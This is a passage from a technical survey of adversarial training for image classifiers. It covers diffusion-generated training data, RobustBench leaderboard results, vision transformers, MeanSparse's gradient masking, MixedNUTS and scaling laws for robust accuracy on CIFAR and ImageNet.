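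The table shows robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10 at 8/255. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, using the internal features of a network trained to classify photographs, so a lower FID is better.

| Source of the million images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | – | 54.44% |
| One Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
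| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN, a generative adversarial network | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The second row is the strangest result. A Gaussian fitted to the pixels of 5,000 frog images produces blurry smears, yet adding a million such images improved robustness by 0.93 points, about as much as TRADES or weight averaging adds.

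DDPM did far better than the rest, and with enough samples it could replace the real photographs. A WRN-28-10 trained on a million DDPM images alone reached 58.43%, four points more than one trained on the 50,000 originals. The larger WRN-70-16 improved from 57.14% to 63.58% with a million DDPM images, and to 66.10% with 100 million and longer training. The same architecture had reached 65.87% with real photographs from the withdrawn collection.

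At about the same time, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) got very similar results in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. Adding DDPM images raised a WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 60.6%, slightly above the 59.53% of the network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra real images. Adding StyleGAN images instead lowered it to 52.5%. Gowal and colleagues gained nearly four points from a StyleGAN2, perhaps because they tuned the mixing proportion separately for each generator. Both groups ranked the diffusion model first.

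Choosing by FID would have led to the wrong generator in both papers, because StyleGAN had the better score. Sehwag and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts robustness more reliably. They started from a theorem about a classifier's average robustness, meaning the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. If the generated images of each class can be turned into the real ones by moving each image a distance of D on average, the classifier's average robustness on the two sets differs by at most D.

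This distance is hard to compute from samples, so they estimated it by training a network to tell generated images from real ones. An attacker perturbed both kinds of image, and they recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell as the attack radius grew. Without an attack, even a four-layer network could detect nearly every generated image from every generator. A very small perturbation made DDPM images almost impossible to distinguish from real ones, while StyleGAN images required a larger one. A score based on the area under the curve of accuracy against attack radius ranked seven generators in the same order as the robustness of classifiers trained with their images.

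### Making, labelling, filtering and mixing

Most later work follows the recipe in Wang, Pang and colleagues' *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). They kept almost all of the training procedure that Rebuffi and colleagues had used with DDPM images, but generated the images with a newer diffusion model, EDM.

EDM starts from random noise and removes it in about 20 steps. Wang and colleagues used a version that takes the desired class as an input, so every image comes with a label and needs no pseudo-label. To make their set of a million images, they generated five million, scored each with an ordinary WRN-28-10 classifier, and kept the top 20% in each class. They didn't filter the larger sets.

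An epoch is always 50,000 images, however many synthetic ones exist, so the compute per epoch doesn't change. Each epoch has 15,000 real and 35,000 synthetic images when there are a million synthetic images to draw from, and 10,000 real and 40,000 synthetic when there are more. The network trains on both kinds with TRADES, and the final model uses weight averaging.

A 400-epoch run with a million synthetic images uses each synthetic image about 14 times and each real image 120 times. The longest WRN-28-10 run, with 20 million synthetic images and 2,400 epochs, uses each synthetic image about five times and each real image 480 times. It uses the real images more often than a 400-epoch run without synthetic data, which overfits badly. Yet the long run shows no robust overfitting, presumably because four fifths of every batch is synthetic images that the network has trained on only a few times.

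### How much each million adds

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack is 55.27% with no synthetic images, 63.35% with 1 million and 67.31% with 20 million. These figures exaggerate the effect of quantity because the models given more images also trained for longer. The first figure is for a WRN-34-10 that Huang and colleagues list after 200 epochs of training. The other two are for WRN-28-10s that Wang and colleagues trained for 400 and 2,400 epochs.

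Wang and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison, in which every network is a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. These are the AutoAttack accuracies.

| Synthetic images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
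| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million images add nine points, and the next 49 million add just over one. Five repeats of the one-million run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the later gains are probably real but small. Robust overfitting has disappeared by 500,000 images, which removes most of the need for early stopping.

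Most of the remaining improvement comes from longer training. With 20 million images and larger batches, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without synthetic images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. Having many images therefore helps mainly because it lets a network train for longer without overfitting.

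Extra data also replaces the benefit of stronger augmentation. CutMix raised robust accuracy by about three points when Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with weight averaging and trained on CIFAR-10 alone. With a million synthetic images added, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, and none of the four other augmentations that Wang and colleagues tried beat simple padding, cropping and flipping.

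The gains in robust accuracy vary between datasets. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-28-10 reached 35.65% with 1 million synthetic images and 38.83% with 50 million, compared with 28.86% for an earlier WRN-34-10 trained without any. On SVHN, using 50 million images and training longer raised robust accuracy from 56.83% to 64.01%.

### How can a generator add anything?

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs has no other source of information about what the classes look like. The lower bound from Schmidt and colleagues covers every procedure that starts from n examples, including training a generator on them and then training a classifier on its output, so generated images can't get around it. If they help on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD training must not have been using all the information in the original photographs.

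Gowal and colleagues suggest that a good generator produces varied images that complement the training set. To measure this, they took 10,000 images from each source and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the rest of the sample. When they blended training images with mixup, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time and a test image only 4% of the time. For DDPM, the two shares were almost equal, at 29.3% and 29.2%. Since DDPM wasn't trained on the test images, this suggests that it fills in the space between training images and doesn't just copy them. The comparison relies on distances between a network's internal features, which Gowal and colleagues call an inaccurate measure, but it fits their robustness results better than FID does.

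They also tried to explain the blurry Gaussian images. For a classifier with unlimited capacity, they proved that generated data can give optimal robustness under three conditions:

- the classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels is right on all realistic images;
- the generator never produces images that are adversarial examples for that classifier;
- every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

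None of these conditions requires most of the images to look real. But a real network has limited capacity and uses some of it to classify unrealistic images, so a generator that produces more realistic ones helps more. The conditions are also stricter than necessary in practice. With pseudo-labels from a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, a WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15%.

Model capacity seemed to matter on ImageNet. Adding five million DDPM-generated images raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy at 4/255 from 44.44% to 45.30%, but raised a smaller ResNet-50's only from 42.57% to 42.75%. Both gains are small, though, and ImageNet's more than one million real photographs may already supply much of the variety that generated images would add.

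### Why RobustBench doesn't count it as extra data

In *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues mark leaderboard entries that use extra data because it gives "a clear advantage" in both clean and robust accuracy. Synthetic images also improve both, but an early version of the leaderboard lists a model trained with a million of them as using no extra data. This is probably because the category depends on where the information comes from, not on how many images the network trains on. Sehwag, who is also an author of *RobustBench*, and his colleagues describe the category as the one without extra real-world data. Images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training set meet that condition.

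The rule is reasonable, but it depends on what the generator was trained on. Wang and colleagues showed this on Tiny-ImageNet. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while adding a million from a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The mixing proportions also differed, but most of the roughly eight-point difference presumably came from ImageNet's additional photographs, passed on through the generator, so synthetic images of this kind are effectively outside data.

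The "no extra data" category also doesn't account for computation. It can include both a model trained on 50,000 images and one trained on 50 million images that needed a diffusion model to generate them.

### Using the diffusion model's features

If a diffusion model extracts more from the training images than a classifier does, its internal activations may be useful as well as its output. Huang and colleagues also use these activations, in the extra loss term already mentioned alongside TRADES. Their method, called diffusion representation alignment, works as follows for each training image.

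1. Add a small, fixed amount of noise to the clean image, run it through a frozen diffusion model, and record the activations near the middle of the model.
2. Run the attacked version of the image through the classifier and record the classifier's internal features.
3. Convert the classifier's features to the format of the diffusion model's activations with a small extra network, the projection head, which trains alongside the classifier.
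4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two, multiply it by 1.2, and subtract the result from the TRADES loss.

The diffusion model and the projection head play no part once training ends, so the finished classifier is as fast as before.

Huang and colleagues argue that the diffusion model's features are a good target because they are varied and mildly robust. PGD training keeps the features of clean and attacked images close together, but it also reduces their variety across images. The diffusion model's features are also less sensitive to pixel-level detail than an ordinary classifier's, probably because the model was trained on noisy images.

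The table gives AutoAttack accuracies, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. ViT-B is a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-B a modern convolutional network.

| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
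| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | none | 51.62% | 52.95% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

The first row bears on the puzzle about generators. The diffusion model had learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, and the classifier trained on no generated images, yet its robust accuracy rose by 2.4 points and its clean accuracy by 4.6. Part of the benefit must therefore come from what the diffusion model has learned about images, not from how many it can produce. The gain shrinks to about half a point with 20 million synthetic images, which suggests that training on those images already gives the classifier much of the same knowledge.

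Huang and colleagues tried the simpler approach of turning the diffusion model itself into the classifier and training it adversarially. Without synthetic data, this got 55.76%, two points less than with alignment, and each epoch took 1.35 times as long.

On ImageNet, alignment also raised clean accuracy by 1.9 to 2.6 points. The synthetic images alone added 4.9 points of robust accuracy for the ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for the ViT-B/16, much more than Gowal and colleagues had gained with DDPM. But the networks' initial weights came from DINOv3, a family of models pretrained without labels on a far larger collection of images, so the ImageNet results do depend on outside data.

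### Is image quality the main cause?

Wang and colleagues credit their improvement to better images, as do later researchers studying scaling laws. Wang's group varied image quality directly by changing the number of steps EDM takes to remove noise. Each row uses a million images and a WRN-28-10.

| Generator | Steps | FID | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, given the class | 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
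| EDM, given the class | 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| EDM, given the class | 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% |
| EDM, not given the class | 20 | 1.96 | 62.45% |

In the first three rows, robust accuracy rises as FID falls, though the differences are only about half a point. The images in the last row, however, have a better FID than those in the first row but produce a less robust network. Wrong labels could explain this, because images generated without a class need pseudo-labels. If so, part of Wang and colleagues' advantage over DDPM, which also generated images without classes, came from better labels rather than better images.

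Even very poor images help. Images generated in only five steps had an FID of 35.54, worse than the VDVAE's in Gowal and colleagues' comparison. The network trained with them still reached about 57%, compared with 54.37% without synthetic images and 55.51% with the VDVAE's.

Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the most important factor. They counted how many independent directions in a classifier's features are needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training needed 14, and one trained with synthetic images needed 11. Alignment without synthetic images raised the number to 42. They link the lower figure to an earlier finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. They suggest, as a direction for further work, that synthetic images may help by steering the network towards a few features that generalise well. The drop from 14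 to 11 is weak evidence for this.

However, being easy to classify can't be the only reason generated images help. When Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 only on BigGAN images, it reached about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on real photographs. The network trained only on DDPM images reached about 64% on DDPM images, but did 15 points better than the BigGAN-trained network on real photographs.

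## What are the best leaderboard entries made of?

The top networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard combine PGD training with the TRADES loss, weight averaging and millions of synthetic images, usually in a very large WideResNet. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 robust models for the L-infinity norm. The leader, with 73.71% robust accuracy, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

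In Bunzel's count, though, the newest of the 98 entries dates from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 74.97%, but isn't on the leaderboard.

The table below includes two other entries not yet discussed. Peng and colleagues' *Robust Principles* (2023) redesigned the WideResNet, and MeanSparse (2024) modifies a network after training. Each accuracy is the lowest that RobustBench records for that network at 8/255, except in the last row, which gives Wu and colleagues' own AutoAttack result.

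| Year | Work | Network (parameters) | Extra images | Robust accuracy | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 (46M) | none | 44.04% | PGD training |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 (46M) | none | 53.08% | TRADES, short schedule |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 (36M) | 500,000 photographs | 59.53% | unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 (267M) | 500,000 photographs | 65.87% | size, weight averaging |
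| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 (267M) | 500,000 photographs | 66.56% | CutMix with averaging |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 (267M) | 100M synthetic | 66.10% | no outside photographs |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 (267M) | 50M synthetic | 70.69% | better diffusion model |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | RaWRN-70-16 (267M) | 50M synthetic | 71.07% | redesigned network |
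| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 (about 365M) | 300M synthetic | 73.71% | more images, longer training |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | WRN-94-16, modified | 300M synthetic | 75.28%, later 73.10% | change after training |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 (302M) | 50M synthetic | 74.97% | vision transformer |

The 66.10% reached in 2021 was a record only among networks trained without outside photographs. MeanSparse's 75.28% was the highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard, but its accuracy fell below that under an attack adapted to the method.

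### The shared recipe

Wang, Pang and colleagues' training procedure has become the standard one. Bartoldson and colleagues followed it closely and give these settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack in training | 10 PGD steps of 2/255 |
| Loss | TRADES, β = 5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 |
| Weight averaging | decay rate τ = 0.995 |
| Activation function | SiLU |
| Optimiser | stochastic gradient descent, Nesterov momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 |
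| Learning rate | cosine schedule; 0.3 for up to 10M images, 0.2 for up to 200M, 0.1 for 300M |
| Batch size | 1,024 for up to 10M images, 2,048 for more |

Label smoothing trains the model toward less confident predictions. With a smoothing factor of 0.1 and ten classes, the target probability is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0.

SiLU is a smooth replacement for ReLU. It multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input, so an input of 1 gives 0.73, an input of −1 gives −0.27, and large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged. Unlike ReLU, it has no kink at zero, so the gradients that PGD follows change more gradually.

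The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. The rate is half its peak halfway through the decline and about 15% of its peak three quarters of the way through. Rice and colleagues showed that the schedule alone doesn't prevent robust overfitting.

Wu and colleagues used four synthetic images for every real one, as Wang, Pang and colleagues had, but dropped early stopping. They trained on the whole training set and tested the last checkpoint.

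### Which ingredients have a measured effect?

The RobustBench leaderboard includes several pairs of networks that differ mainly in one ingredient. Each pair comes from the same paper or from papers with nearly the same recipe.

| Change | Setting | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add outside photographs | WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.73 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | with outside photographs, same paper | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.11 |
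| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 100M synthetic images, Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.72 |
| 70 layers to 106 | 1M synthetic images, Rebuffi and colleagues | 64.20% | 64.58% | 0.38 |
| Add weight averaging | a redesigned WRN-34 with outside data | 61.56% | 62.54% | 0.98 |
| WRN-70-16 to RaWRN-70-16 | 50M synthetic images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

These comparisons are weaker evidence than proper ablations, because the leaderboard doesn't record every training setting and researchers may have tuned some settings separately for each network. Still, both comparisons of WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16 show a gain of roughly three points for about seven times as many parameters. The gain from weight averaging is also within the range seen in controlled experiments.

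The jump from 44.04% to 53.08% is a poor measure of how much TRADES helps, since plain PGD training with early stopping scores 53.42% on the same leaderboard, although it uses a network twice as wide, a WRN-34-20.

The 4.6-point gain from Gowal and colleagues' 66.10% to Wang, Pang and colleagues' 70.69% is easier to interpret. According to Wu and colleagues, both runs trained a WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs with batches of 1,024. The later run used half as many synthetic images, so the number of images can't explain the gain. The new diffusion model is the most plausible cause, through better images, better labels or both.

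Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 73.71% record, changed at least four things from the setup of Wang, Pang and colleagues. They used six times as many synthetic images, from a generator with an FID of 1.65 instead of 1.82. Their network had 94 layers instead of 70, and they trained it for the equivalent of 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000. The three-point gain is the combined effect of all the changes.

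Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a smaller network, a WRN-82-8, which reaches 71.59%. It has about 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as a WRN-70-16, and they report that training it took no more computation than the earlier 70.69% record. So at least 0.9 points came from better images and from using the computation to train on more of them, without extra computation or a bigger network.

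### Redesigning the convolutional network

WideResNets have dominated the CIFAR leaderboards partly because researchers keep choosing them to make their results comparable. Bartoldson and colleagues used a standard WideResNet because it was the common choice, even though they knew that Peng and colleagues' design had scored higher.

Peng and colleagues' design follows three rules. The first keeps the ratio of width to depth within a set range. The second has the stem, the layers that first process the pixels, use overlapping convolutions instead of cutting the image into separate patches. The third adds a smooth activation function and a squeeze-and-excitation unit to each residual block. The unit averages each channel over the image and uses the averages to set how much each channel is scaled.

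With 50 million synthetic images, the rules together added 0.38 points, or 38 test images. For the same two networks, Huang and colleagues also report that clean accuracy rose by only 0.02 points, accuracy at the smaller radius of 2/255 stayed at 89.71%, and accuracy under L2 attacks of radius 0.5 fell from 69.78% to 68.71%. The redesign may matter more when data are scarcer, but at the top of the leaderboard the improvement is very small and doesn't extend to L2 attacks.

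### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses an operation called attention to pass information between every pair of patches. In the names ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, B stands for base, L for large, and 2 for patches of 2 by 2 pixels, so a CIFAR image becomes 256 patches. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels, which is an advantage on small datasets because a transformer has to learn from data which patches belong together.

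Earlier transformers did badly on CIFAR-10. The best of them on the leaderboard scores 57.58%, even with outside data. Wu and colleagues argued that the problem was overfitting, and tested this by varying the share of synthetic images in a ViT-B/2's training data. After 1,000 epochs on real images alone, the model's accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85%. With nine synthetic images for every real one, it was 73.77%. Synthetic images alone gave 73.56%, so including the real images made little difference.

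In the main comparison, a ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images, compared with 70.69% for the WRN-70-16. The ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the WRN-70-16, and needs 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion.

The two runs also differed in some settings. Wu and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of a running average of the gradient. Lion raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so it doesn't explain the transformer's lead. But the transformer did need Lion. With ordinary gradient descent and the learning rates used for the WideResNets, its clean accuracy was only 75.06%.

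They also lowered β from 5 to 3 and raised label smoothing from 0.1 to 0.4. With the standard values of both, the ViT-B/2 scored 71.07%, still about 0.4 points ahead. Label smoothing of 0.1 was half a point better than none, and higher values made no clear further difference. The effect of β was measured on a ViT-B/2 with label smoothing of 0.4.

| Accuracy | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
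|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| AutoAttack | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

When Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, raising β from 2 to 5 raised their ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Here it adds no robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The differences in robust accuracy are close to the noise, since Huang and colleagues' repeated runs of a similar ViT-B/2 had a standard deviation of 0.18 points, but the fall in clean accuracy is too large and regular to be chance. Wang, Pang and colleagues found β = 5 best for WideResNets with synthetic data, so the change seems to come from the transformer and not just from the extra images.

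The improvement from 71.31% to the record of 74.97% came from using a larger network and training it for longer. Training the ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs instead of the original 2,000 gave 72.52%, while switching to the larger ViT-L/2 for 2,000 epochs gave 72.17%. The record run trained the ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs. (The paper gives this result as 74.94% in one place.) At the reported speed of 3.18 updates a second, that run would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large part of one of Google's AI supercomputers.

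The comparison with the WRN-94-16 is fairly strong evidence that transformers do better. Both networks trained for about 10,000 epochs, and the WideResNet had more parameters and six times as many synthetic images, of better quality, yet the transformer was 1.26 points more robust and 2.08 points more accurate on clean images. Transformers' robustness also transfers better to L2 attacks. Huang and colleagues list the smaller ViT-B/2 at 72.00% under these attacks, more than two points above the WRN-70-16, although both trained only against L-infinity attacks.

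Wu and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses whole objects, while the WideResNet relies mainly on the centre of the image. Their evidence is a set of heat maps for a few test images, which is too little to establish why the transformer is more robust.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is meant to make a trained network more robust without retraining it. It records the mean and spread of the values in each channel over the training images and inserts an operator alongside each activation function. If a value lies within a set fraction of the spread from its channel's mean, the operator replaces it with the mean, and it leaves other values unchanged.

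Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.05. A value of 0.43 becomes 0.40. If an attacker pushes the value to 0.44, it still becomes 0.40, so the attack has no effect on this channel. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to correct classification, but an attacker can combine thousands of them.

The same operator interferes with the test. For inputs between 0.35 and 0.45 the output is constant, so its slope is zero and PGD gets no signal through this channel. But moving the input from 0.44 to 0.46 makes the output jump from 0.40 to 0.46. Athalye and colleagues described this shattered-gradient problem for defences that round pixel values. Here, though, it affects only the values near their means, and the rest still carry a gradient.

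Their remedy, BPDA, applies directly and replaces the operator with a smooth function on the backward pass. RobustBench now lists results for both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA on the CIFAR MeanSparse models, and these attacks remove the whole gain. The table also includes the other MeanSparse models from the *RobustBench* software documentation, where Croce and colleagues give the lowest known accuracy but not the attack that produced it.

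| Dataset and norm | Base network | Base accuracy | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | WRN-70-16 | 84.97% | – | 84.33% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
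| ImageNet, L-infinity | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | – | 58.22% |

All six modified networks score lower than their base networks. Five of the drops are under 0.7 points and may partly reflect the additional attacks, since most of the base networks were tested with AutoAttack alone. The RaWRN-70-16 lost 2.1 points, which looks like a real decline. None of the reported improvements of 1 to 2.5 points remains.

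RobustBench flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable, and it flags none of the MeanSparse models on CIFAR. The automatic check relies on Square Attack, so it can miss a network whose gradients are only partly masked.

An older entry had a similar history. In 2021, *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points* added a block that follows a differential equation to Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record until 2024. Adversarial examples built on the original network, without the new block, lowered the score to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56%. Attacking through the original network takes little compute and is apparently quite an effective test of any method that adds a component to an already robust network.

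### MixedNUTS

MixedNUTS (2024) is designed to improve clean accuracy rather than set a robustness record. It runs an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one on the same image and averages their class probabilities, giving more weight to the adversarially trained one. Neither network needs further training.

MixedNUTS relies on a robust network's tendency to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, with or without an attack. It increases this difference by transforming the robust network's scores, using only three adjustable parameters.

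Suppose there are two classes, and the robust network has a weight of 0.55. An attack makes the ordinary network give the wrong class a probability of 1. If the robust network gives the correct class 0.8, the mixture gives it 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the attack succeeds. If the transformation first raises 0.8 to 0.95, the mixture gives the correct class 0.52, and the attack fails. On a clean image where the robust network gives the correct class only 0.45, the ordinary network might give it 0.99. The mixture then gives it 0.69, which corrects the robust network's mistake.

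The table compares the mixtures with leading single networks on the same leaderboards, using figures from RobustBench and Croce and colleagues.

| Dataset | Single network: clean | Single network: robust | MixedNUTS: clean | MixedNUTS: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

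On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, a much better tradeoff than adjusting β has given. It requires running a second network at test time, a ResNet-152 on the CIFAR datasets. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from the same line of work, trained a third network to set the mixing weight. It reached 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 38.72% robust accuracy.

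Mixtures can mask gradients too, because an attack may keep targeting a network it has already fooled. MixedNUTS therefore reports results under its own adaptive version of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 69.71% under this attack and 70.08% under the standard version. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only 0.11 points. These small gaps are a better sign than MeanSparse's two-point drop, although the same people designed the defense and the adaptive attack.

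### How the ImageNet leaders differ

On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, the top entries rely more on large pretrained networks than on synthetic images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) attributes the CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images and the ImageNet records to bigger models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. Swin is a transformer whose patches exchange information mainly within small windows, which limits the computation needed for large images.

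The top ImageNet entry in RobustBench, the leaderboard published by Croce and colleagues, is MIMIR, a Swin-L at 59.68% whose method has the network reconstruct partly hidden images. Another Swin-L follows at 59.56%, a difference of six images in a test set of 5,000.

Size has a clear effect within each family of networks. Each row below comes from a single paper, so the training should be similar across a row.

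| Family | Tiny | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem | 49.46% | 52.42% | 56.14% | 57.70% |
| ConvNeXt | – | – | 55.82% | 58.48% |
| Swin | – | – | 56.16% | 59.56% |

By comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 scores 34.96%, and Peng and colleagues' redesigned WideResNet 48.94%.

Training the first family took two attack steps per image instead of ten, so each update needed about three forward and backward passes instead of eleven. The networks also started from strong pretrained weights, so they had less to learn during adversarial training. The convolutional stem, which Peng and colleagues also recommend, made these networks more robust to L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training.

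Synthetic images are starting to help here as well. Huang and colleagues reached 56.42% with a ConvNeXt-B, synthetic images and alignment, which is slightly above every base-sized network in the table but more than three points below the best large ones.

### CIFAR-100 and L2

The leading methods rank in much the same order on the other two CIFAR tracks as on CIFAR-10. Wang, Pang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 leads both leaderboards. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2, trained for 6,000 epochs, beats it on both tracks but is not listed on either leaderboard.

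| Track | WRN-70-16: clean | WRN-70-16: robust | ViT-L/2: clean | ViT-L/2: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 97.00% | 86.06% |

On CIFAR-100, the transformer nearly matches MixedNUTS in clean accuracy and exceeds it by more than two points in robust accuracy, without a second network. The smaller ViT-B/2, at 42.74%, only ties with the WideResNet in robustness after 2,000 epochs, but its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher. The WideResNet's robust accuracy is 42.67% under AutoAttack, and according to RobustBench, a newer attack, MALT, lowers that by only 0.01 points, or one test image.

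The networks in the L2 row were trained against L2 attacks. The WRN-70-16 trained against L-infinity attacks has 69.78% accuracy at the same L2 radius, about 15 points lower.

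## How far can scale take the recipe?

The top network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard ranks first partly because of scale. Bartoldson and colleagues chose its settings using a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They also used the law to estimate how robust a network the recipe could produce with far more computation.

### The runs and the fitted law

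They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven sets of different quality, with FIDs from 35.54 (worst) to 1.65 (best), and three of the sets had at most 30 million images. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the runs measure the value of new images, not repeated ones. After training, they attacked the test images with 40 PGD steps and recorded the TRADES loss.

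Their main formula is

loss = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A is 6.69. The other two quantities depend on image quality:

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the floor on the loss, which remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited images. This floor is 0.56 at an FID of 1.65 and 0.48 for perfect images. Worse images raise the floor but lower B, which means that adding poor images reduces the loss by less than adding good ones.

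Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to at most five of the seven levels of image quality. They held out two sets, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76, and the formula accurately predicted the losses on both. It fitted the worst images poorly, so they built a more complex formula for those. They also excluded small networks trained on large, high-quality datasets, which did worse than the formula predicts.

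### Splitting the computation

Adversarial training on one image takes 27 times the computation of a forward pass, compared with about three times for ordinary training. Ten attack steps account for 20 of the 27, because each needs a forward pass and a backward pass that computes only the image gradient. The TRADES loss and the weight update account for the rest. The total is nine times the computation of ordinary training, a little less than the factor of eleven obtained by counting every backward pass equally.

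For these WideResNets, training takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a network with 1% more parameters must train on about 1% fewer images. The larger network lowers the first term of the loss by 0.24%, and the smaller dataset raises the second by 0.23%. At the best split these two changes cancel, so the two terms are almost equal.

The previous best model, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was far from that balance. It was trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. At those values the model-size term is about 0.06 and the data term is about 0.11, so the network was too large for its data.

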